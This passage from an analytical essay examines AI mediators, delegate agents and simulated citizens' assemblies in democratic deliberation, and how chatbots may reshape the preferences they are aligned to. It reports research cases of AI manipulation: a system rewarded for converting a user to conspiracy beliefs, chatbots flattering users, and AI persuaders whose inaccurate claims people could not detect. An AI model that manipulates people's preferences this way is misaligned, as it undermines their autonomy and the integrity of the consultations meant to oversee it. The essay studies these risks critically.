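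People may also accept the machine for poor reasons. In *AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes*, a letter to *Science*, the philosopher Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg (2025) argue that participants may trust the system because they think it is objective, without understanding design choices such as the ranking method. These choices are not neutral. The developers' choice of the Schulze method is defensible, but so is a rule that gives the most dissatisfied member more weight, and an earlier version of the system experimented with such rules.

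In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, Henrik Skaug Sætra warns that people who believe a statement is neutral have less reason to examine it, and that the system may then become what he calls a "consensus machine". He also points out that the experiments didn't measure whether participants came to respect or understand each other. Democrats and Republicans warmed to each other after a weekend together in America in One Room, but nobody has shown that reading a well-drafted statement has the same effect.

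The developers expect distrust as well as excessive trust, and propose letting participants see and correct the model's predictions about them. Farah could then point out that she prefers Open to Trial. Her correction would improve the prediction and give her a better reason to trust the result than the belief that computers are impartial. Checking the predictions would take more of her time, though, and saving time is much of the machine's appeal.

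### Delegates that deliberate while their users are away

Users of the Habermas Machine still have to read, write and vote. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website that removes most of this work by giving each user an AI agent. Michiel Bakker, one of the Habermas Machine's lead developers, co-wrote the paper. At the time of writing, the site had 159 agents, which had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 deliberations.

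The agent interviews its user and keeps a written memory of the user's views. It looks through the open deliberations at intervals the user has chosen and joins those where it judges its memory to be sufficient. It then writes an opinion on the user's behalf, ranks the statements other agents have proposed, and may add one of its own. The Schulze method picks the winning statement. Users can also direct their agent to a particular deliberation, in which case it first interviews them about the topic.

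To check how well agents represented people, Low and colleagues scored how similar the opinions within each deliberation were, with higher scores meaning more alike. Opinions that agents wrote from memory alone scored 0.745, while those that followed an interview on the topic scored 0.649. In the most extreme case, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words, "Technical safety governance is". Agents whose longer memories gave them more information about their users wrote opinions that were, if anything, slightly more like everyone else's.

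The researchers suspect that the agents were expressing the language model's default view of a topic instead of the user's. Agents that users ran themselves, presumably on a wider range of models, were just as alike (0.747), so switching models may not solve the problem. The comparison is limited because only 33 opinions followed an interview on the topic, and people who sit through an interview may have more distinctive views to begin with. People can also agree in substance and differ only in how they write. But if delegates share a default view, a deliberation among 54 of them could show near-consensus even when the people they represent disagree.

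The site's main safeguard is that users can correct anything their agent has written, after which the site recalculates the result. Each week it emails users about one recent action, which a language model has chosen as the most likely to misrepresent them. Most of what an agent does will never appear in these emails. When somebody proposes a new statement, the site places it in the middle of every existing agent's ranking until that agent next looks at it. This is a sensible way to keep the calculation running, but it means a user's vote temporarily includes a judgement on a statement that neither she nor her agent has read, and that judgement is a poor guide to what she thinks.

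### Simulating the whole assembly

Habermolt has users who can object, unlike the simulated citizens' assembly that Mazeika and others used in *Utility Engineering* (2025) to adjust an AI model's values. Revel and Pénigaud place that work among proposals to treat the outcomes of simulated assemblies as legitimate and use them to align powerful AI systems with human values.

A real assembly takes months, while a simulated one could consider thousands of questions and be rerun with a different briefing. Simulation could make it much easier to test whether the town's two briefings produce different majorities.

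But then AI models are playing the citizens whose verdict corrects an AI model, so any slant in how they portray people can pass into the verdict and on to the model being trained. Habermolt's agents tended to sound alike even though they had interviewed real users, which is a reason to doubt that demographic descriptions would produce convincing citizens. Low and colleagues add that the people being simulated generally can't see or correct what a model attributes to them. For example, a shopkeeper who opposed the closure might learn that simulated shopkeepers had accepted it, and have no one to tell that she disagreed.

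### Whether a predicted change of mind can bind anyone

Suppose the council simulates a discussion among the town's 100 residents and announces that, after hearing all the arguments, the residents would vote to keep the street open. The most obvious worry is that the prediction is wrong. Revel and Pénigaud report that Remesh, a consultation platform that fills in votes people did not cast, claims to get 75 to 80 per cent of them right. Even a more accurate model could reverse a decision. If 60 residents would really support closure after a discussion and 40 would oppose it, a model that is right about all the opponents but mistakes 12 supporters for opponents is correct about 88 residents, yet it predicts a vote of 52 to 48 against closure. The result changes because all 12 errors go in the same direction. If they were split evenly between supporters and opponents, they would cancel out.

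The argument shouldn't rest on such errors, because better models may reduce them. Revel and Pénigaud recall *Franchise*, a 1955 story by Isaac Asimov in which a computer interviews one voter and works out who should govern. Even a computer that never made a mistake would have to be told which discussion to predict. It could predict that Thomas would agree with whichever doctor he saw, but it couldn't determine which answer was his considered view, so whoever specified the simulated briefing would be choosing the result.

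This makes the circularity worse. The test in step 1 could at least detect an organiser who ignored the final votes. In a simulation, people cast no final votes, because the model supplies the discussion and perhaps their initial preferences as well. The outcome agrees with the simulated participants because the organiser produced them too.

Suppose everyone accepts one specification of a fair discussion, and the computer correctly predicts that it would lead Farah to favour closing the street. A defender of relying on this prediction might appeal to Habermas, whose principle asks what people *could* agree to, or to Fishkin, who treats a deliberative poll as evidence of what the public *would* think. But Habermas also wanted real discussion, with nobody answering for anyone else, and Fishkin's participants really do change their minds. A persuaded Farah would have reasons she could explain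 and reconsider, while the actual Farah has only a report that such reasons exist. If she must comply because of that report, she is deferring blindly, in Lafont's sense, to an imaginary version of herself.

Democratic decisions can bind people who disagree with them. The 40 residents who lose a vote have to accept the result although they haven't changed their minds. But they had votes, and they can try to persuade the others before the next one. Someone whose vote a model has predicted has exercised neither power. Her predicted agreement can't make up for this, just as a bank can't collect repayments from her on a loan she never signed for, even if it correctly predicted that she would have signed.

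The defender could instead argue that simulated assemblies should have authority because they make better decisions than real voters. Estlund's question to experts, "what makes you boss?", then applies to the simulation. More importantly, the argument no longer depends on what Farah would think. If the simulation binds her because it is usually right, it would bind her just as much if it predicted that she would never be persuaded.

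Predicted preferences are worth considering in some cases. When a patient is unconscious, doctors and relatives reasonably ask what she would have wanted, because she can't tell them and the decision can't wait. Future generations can't speak for themselves either, and a careful simulation might represent them better than a meeting where people overlook them. Neither case supports a council using predictions in place of its residents' own answers, because the council can ask them.

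A delegate that someone has chosen can vote with her authority. If Farah tells her agent to vote for Trial, she has authorised that vote, much as a shareholder does when she appoints a proxy, and she can reasonably accept a result she helped to produce in this way. But deliberation requires the agent to be open to persuasion. An agent that never departs from Farah's stated views is only voting for her. If another agent persuades it to support Open, its position changes while Farah's own view stays the same. Her original instruction doesn't authorise a vote for Open unless she also told the agent to follow the better argument, in which case she has trusted it to judge which argument is better.

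Under a better arrangement, the agent would present its change of position to its user as a proposal. It would tell Farah which argument had persuaded it, give her the best counterargument, and leave her vote unchanged until she answered. This would take some of her attention, and the agent would also be well placed to persuade her when it explained its reasons, a risk that grows as AI systems become more persuasive. But she would have accepted or rejected those reasons herself.

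Revel and Pénigaud reach a similar view about collective judgements in general. They hold that no collective will exists independently of the procedures that represent it, so the output of an AI system should be a "compass" for a public that is still making up its mind. They warn against using it for binding decisions, or to justify decisions politicians have already made. On this view, a simulated assembly could help the town before a real one meets. It might reveal an objection missing from the briefing, or predict that shopkeepers would accept a weekend trial if the council compensated them. The council could then put the offer to the shopkeepers, who might turn it down.

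## AI systems that change the preferences they are aligned to

An AI delegate can end up persuading the user it represents, and a chatbot trained on the public's stated values can likewise persuade the public. Suppose a developer asks 1,000 people how its chatbot should behave, trains the chatbot on their answers and releases it. Over the next year, millions of people talk to it about their jobs, their marriages and how to vote. These conversations change some users' values, including what they want from a chatbot. When the developer consults the public again, it is asking people whose views its chatbot has helped to form, and it trains the next version on their answers.

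With a chatbot, the answers to one consultation shape the model, and months of conversations with the model may shape the answers to the next. The town's briefing also changed residents' minds, but residents' votes didn't change it, and the organisers' influence largely ended when everyone went home. The chatbot's effect is also harder to observe than that of a weekend event, because few users will have answered a survey before they first used a chatbot, and people who have never used one become harder to find each year.

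### Adding changeable preferences to the model

AI researchers often represent what a person wants as a reward function, a formula that scores each thing an AI system might do. They then train the system to earn the highest total score. The formula normally stays fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let it change. They extend the Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step decisions, so that it has five parts:

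1. the situations the world can be in
2. the states of mind the person can be in, including her beliefs and emotions as well as her preferences
3. the actions open to the AI system
4. a rule that gives the probability of each next situation and state of mind, given the current ones and the system's action
5. a separate reward function for each state of mind

The fourth part allows the system to influence the person. The fifth means she can score the same action differently at different times, so "maximise her score" is an incomplete instruction until someone decides which of her scores count.

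For example, Joan asks a chatbot for help with two local referendums, a week apart. Each time it can explain both sides, suggest an answer with reasons, or just tell her how to vote. At first she likes to make up her own mind, and she stays that way if the chatbot only explains in the first week. If it suggests or tells, she comes to rely on it, and she still feels that way at the end of the second week. Her scores depend on her state of mind:

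| | Explain | Suggest | Tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Joan | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Reliant Joan | 0 | 5 | 10 |

The chatbot has nine possible plans for the two weeks. These three matter most:

| Plan | Scored by her initial preferences | Scored by her preferences at the time | Scored by her final preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain, then explain | 6 + 6 = **12** | 6 + 6 = 12 | 6 + 6 = 12 |
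| Suggest, then tell | 4 + 0 = 4 | 4 + 10 = **14** | 5 + 10 = 15 |
| Tell, then tell | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 10 = 10 | 10 + 10 = **20** |

Each scoring method picks a different plan, and the other six plans don't win under any of them. Telling Joan how to vote both times scores highest on her final preferences because it makes her easier to please. Those preferences are also used to score the first week, when she would have hated being told how to vote. The middle column adds a 4 from independent Joan to a 10 from reliant Joan, which assumes that both use the same scale. Carroll and colleagues note that this assumption is contested.

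Asking Joan afterwards wouldn't settle the matter. Like Thomas with his two doctors, she would be content whether the chatbot had explained both times or told her both times.

### Eight definitions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which scores count:

| Definition | What the system maximises | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's scores at each moment | It can pay to make her easier to please |
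| Final | Scores by the preferences she ends up with | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial | Scores by the preferences she starts with | It can keep her from changing her mind for good reasons |
| Natural shifts | Scores by the preferences she would have had at each moment without the system | It gives up on helping her improve on these, and can still permit unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time | Real-time scores, using only plans that leave her preferences to develop as they would have anyway | Often the system can do little or nothing |
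| Myopic | Her score for the next step only | It permits quick tricks such as clickbait |
| Privileged | Scores by one state of mind that someone has judged correct | Someone has to choose it |
| Unambiguous improvement | Efficient plans that every version of her rates at least as highly as inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

Carroll and colleagues argue that some current methods resemble the real-time and final definitions. Recommender systems that learn to maximise clicks over time use something close to the real-time definition. Chatbot training in which people compare finished responses is closer to the final definition, which may help explain why chatbots flatter their users. A constitution taken from a single public vote and never updated would be closer to the initial definition.

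A system that follows the initial definition can still harm a person, even though it gains nothing by changing preferences that it will ignore. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man who longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however miserable he becomes.

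In another of their examples, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. He gives a system 10 points each time it leaves him alone and takes away 100 if it shows him a conspiracy theory. Seeing one turns him into a believer, who gives 100 points for each one after that. Over three steps, converting him earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 points, while leaving him alone earns 30. Under the real-time definition, the system should therefore convert him.

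Carroll and colleagues also describe Diana, who is on the sofa and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her into exercising. Once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudges. Her scores are the same as Bob's. Many people would let the trainer nudge Diana but wouldn't let the other system convert Bob, yet any formula that uses only the scores must treat the two cases alike. The constrained and unambiguous-improvement definitions stop the system from converting Bob, but they also stop the trainer from helping Diana.

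A designer could add more detail to the model, such as whether the material Bob saw was true. That would separate these two cases, but someone would have to decide which details matter, and the scores can't determine that. Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no straightforward solution. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a theory of which of a person's preferences count when those preferences change.

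Their examples are simple invented cases in which the designer knows every reward function, so they show what could happen but not how strongly real chatbots influence people.

### How much a conversation changes

For an AI system to change the preferences it is aligned to, public values must affect the model and the model must affect the public. Public values affected a model when Anthropic trained one on a constitution from a public vote. The best evidence for a model's effect on the public comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

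In the first three experiments, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a text conversation with an AI model or a person trying to persuade them, or to a chat with an AI model about something non-political. The persuasive conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told participants whether their partner was human. Afterwards they rated the policy again. The AI models raised agreement by about 13 points relative to the non-political chat, more than any group of people did:

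| Human persuaders | Points by which they raised agreement | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Forty-eight per cent of the people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI model, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI model raised donations by an average of 21.3 pence compared with the non-political chat, and canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence.

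The AI models' advantage seems to come from how much they write. They made about 37 checkable claims in an average conversation. When the researchers limited them to the length and speed of the debaters' messages, the models made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against them. Inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart. A person can therefore take in a lot of information without learning anything true, even though giving people information had seemed one of the more respectable ways to change their minds.

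These results probably overstate the effect of everyday use, because the researchers instructed the models to persuade and paid people to take part. The AI models' effect had also fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 by September 2026, when the researchers surveyed 2,782 participants again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. They detected no remaining effect from the human persuaders and no effect on a new donation. One such conversation a year would therefore barely change the results of an annual consultation. But many people use chatbots every week, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or add to it.

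In the experiment by Hewitt and colleagues, talking to a chatbot changed people's ratings of proposals about how chatbots should behave. This comes closer to the loop, because a developer would collect those opinions in its next consultation. Neither experiment tested the full loop, in which a developer trains a model on people's answers, people use it for months, and the developer then holds a second consultation.

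### Judgements that move without persuasion

A developer that got different answers in its second consultation couldn't assume its chatbot had caused the change. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. The patients differed in traits such as years on the waiting list, number of children and past drinking. The researchers analysed responses from 404 people who completed three to five sessions within about two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six that appeared twice in every session.

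Participants changed their answers to these repeated comparisons 6 to 20 per cent of the time on average, and more often when the choice involved many trade-offs. Some seemed to consider fewer features as time went on, and others may have been tired or distracted. Simple AI models trained on participants' answers made more mistakes about less consistent people, and for the least consistent people these mistakes increased over time.

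No AI system tried to influence anyone in this study, so it is evidence that people's answers are unstable, not that AI systems change the preferences they are aligned to. It gives developers a reason to consult people more than once, and to repeat some questions within each consultation to measure how much answers vary without AI influence. Random reversals should mostly cancel out in a large sample, but a chatbot that millions of people use could push them all in the same direction. A steady shift in the average would therefore give more reason to suspect the chatbot, although news events can also cause one.

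### Which changes are acceptable

A chatbot will affect anyone who uses it for long, and some of the effects are welcome. Researchers have therefore looked for a test that separates acceptable changes from unacceptable ones. In the moral graph method, strangers judged whether someone's new value was wiser than the old one, but the method did not account for how that person had come to hold the new value.

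In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) propose taking account of what people want their preferences to be and how they want those preferences to form. For example, someone with racist instincts may wish she didn't have them. She may also be happy for accurate facts to change her mind but object to subliminal messages, which would leave her unable to understand why she holds the resulting preference.

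This test would respect a person's own standards and rule out some methods that almost everyone rejects. But a chatbot may change those standards too. Reliant Joan might be happy for a chatbot to form her opinions. The developer could record her standards before she starts using the chatbot and hold the chatbot to them. That would apply the initial definition to her standards, with the same drawback that she could never learn better ones.

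Franklin and colleagues see a related difficulty in theories that appeal to what people would want with full information, time to reflect and no pressure. Some people think their truest preferences emerge in emotional moments, so choosing these conditions already expresses a preference about preferences, which brings back the regress. There is also a practical difficulty. Joan may insist on accurate facts, but Hackenburg's participants could hardly recognise inaccurate ones, so someone else would have to check the facts for her.

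Nora Ammann, whom Carroll and colleagues cite, calls the issue the problem of legitimate value change. On this approach, legitimacy depends on whether the change came about in the right way, and the person's endorsement needn't be decisive. Keswani and colleagues, for example, would have AI systems follow moral judgements that develop through experience and reflection, and ignore changes due to tiredness or wandering attention.

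A test like this could distinguish Diana from Bob, whose scores are identical, by how each of them changed. It would also let outsiders object on behalf of the sect member who is content with his teacher. But somebody has to list the legitimate ways of changing a mind. Most people would include reflection, but very few would include deception. A courteous chatbot that makes 37 claims in a quarter of an hour is harder to classify. Habermas's rules wouldn't exclude it, since participants were free to question its claims, yet that freedom didn't keep out false ones.

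Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, would regulate the whole course of a person's interaction with an AI system. They think people have several layers of preference, from passing wants to lasting values, and that AI systems inevitably help to form them. They argue that a system should try to improve people's lives, but only in ways that keep their values coherent, reflectively endorsed, grounded in good information, protected from manipulation, and empowering. For example, a designer would measure how far a person's wants, goals and values conflict over time, and forbid any policy that pushed the total conflict above a set limit.

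The reflective endorsement constraint has the problem that Joan illustrates. Kanwal and Tran judge endorsement by the preferences a person has at the end, and by then reliant Joan would approve of being told how to vote. The constraint on manipulation is meant to rule out such cases, but that requires a definition of manipulation that doesn't depend on her approval. Someone must also set the limits and decide when "the end" is.

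Kanwal and Tran make it easier to see who is responsible, though they don't stop the regress. Their model separates what the AI system does from the design of the interaction, such as the framing of options and the requests for feedback. Designers and institutions control that design, so a regulator could inspect it and demand changes without first working out what Joan really wants.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes aligning AI systems less to preferences and more to standards suited to their role, such as those of a good assistant. Everyone with a stake in a system would negotiate and agree on its standards. A good assistant might have to explain both sides of a referendum even to someone who would rather be told how to vote. This would protect Joan while her preferences were changing, much as a doctor's duties don't lapse when a patient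 becomes too trusting. But the people negotiating the standards would probably be using chatbots too, and someone would have to decide who had a stake.

### Whether asking again corrects the loop

Consulting people repeatedly lets a developer take account of what they learn from using a chatbot, instead of holding them to opinions they formed before they had much experience of one. But Carroll and colleagues warn that retraining a system on fresh preferences may not free people from its influence. If the system has led a user to believe in conspiracy theories, for example, the user's new preferences will include wanting more of them.

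Suppose 52 of 100 people want chatbots to give firm moral advice, and the developer follows the majority. By the next consultation, using the chatbot has won over a tenth of the people who disagreed, and the same happens each time:

| | First consultation | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support if 52 want firm advice at first | 52 | 57 | 61 | 65 |
| Support if 48 want it at first | 48 | 43 | 39 | 35 |

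In the second row, the developer trains the chatbot not to give firm advice, and users get used to that instead. A difference of four people at the start grows to 30. In both cases the developer always follows the majority, and its decisions look more and more popular.

Experience could also make people like a rule less. If firm advice turned out badly and a tenth of its supporters changed their minds, support would fall from 52 to about 47 by the second consultation, and the developer would reverse the rule. Consulting people again can therefore correct a mistake when they notice the harm a rule does, but it reinforces the rule when living with it has made them like it more. Joan's reliance on a chatbot is worrying because it may leave her with less practice at noticing the chatbot's mistakes.

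A developer that consults users about its chatbot's rules could test whether those rules affect their answers by randomly giving some consenting users a chatbot with different rules between consultations. If both groups gave similar answers at the next consultation, the rules probably didn't have much effect. If each group's answers moved towards its own chatbot's rules, the consultation would partly be measuring the developer's influence. If the answers moved away from those rules, users would be correcting the chatbot they had used.

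The experiment couldn't show which group the developer should follow. It also couldn't detect an influence that both chatbots shared, such as making people more comfortable taking advice from a machine. The developer could publish the gap between the groups and leave a regulator or parliament to judge it, although by then many of the people judging it would be regular chatbot users too.
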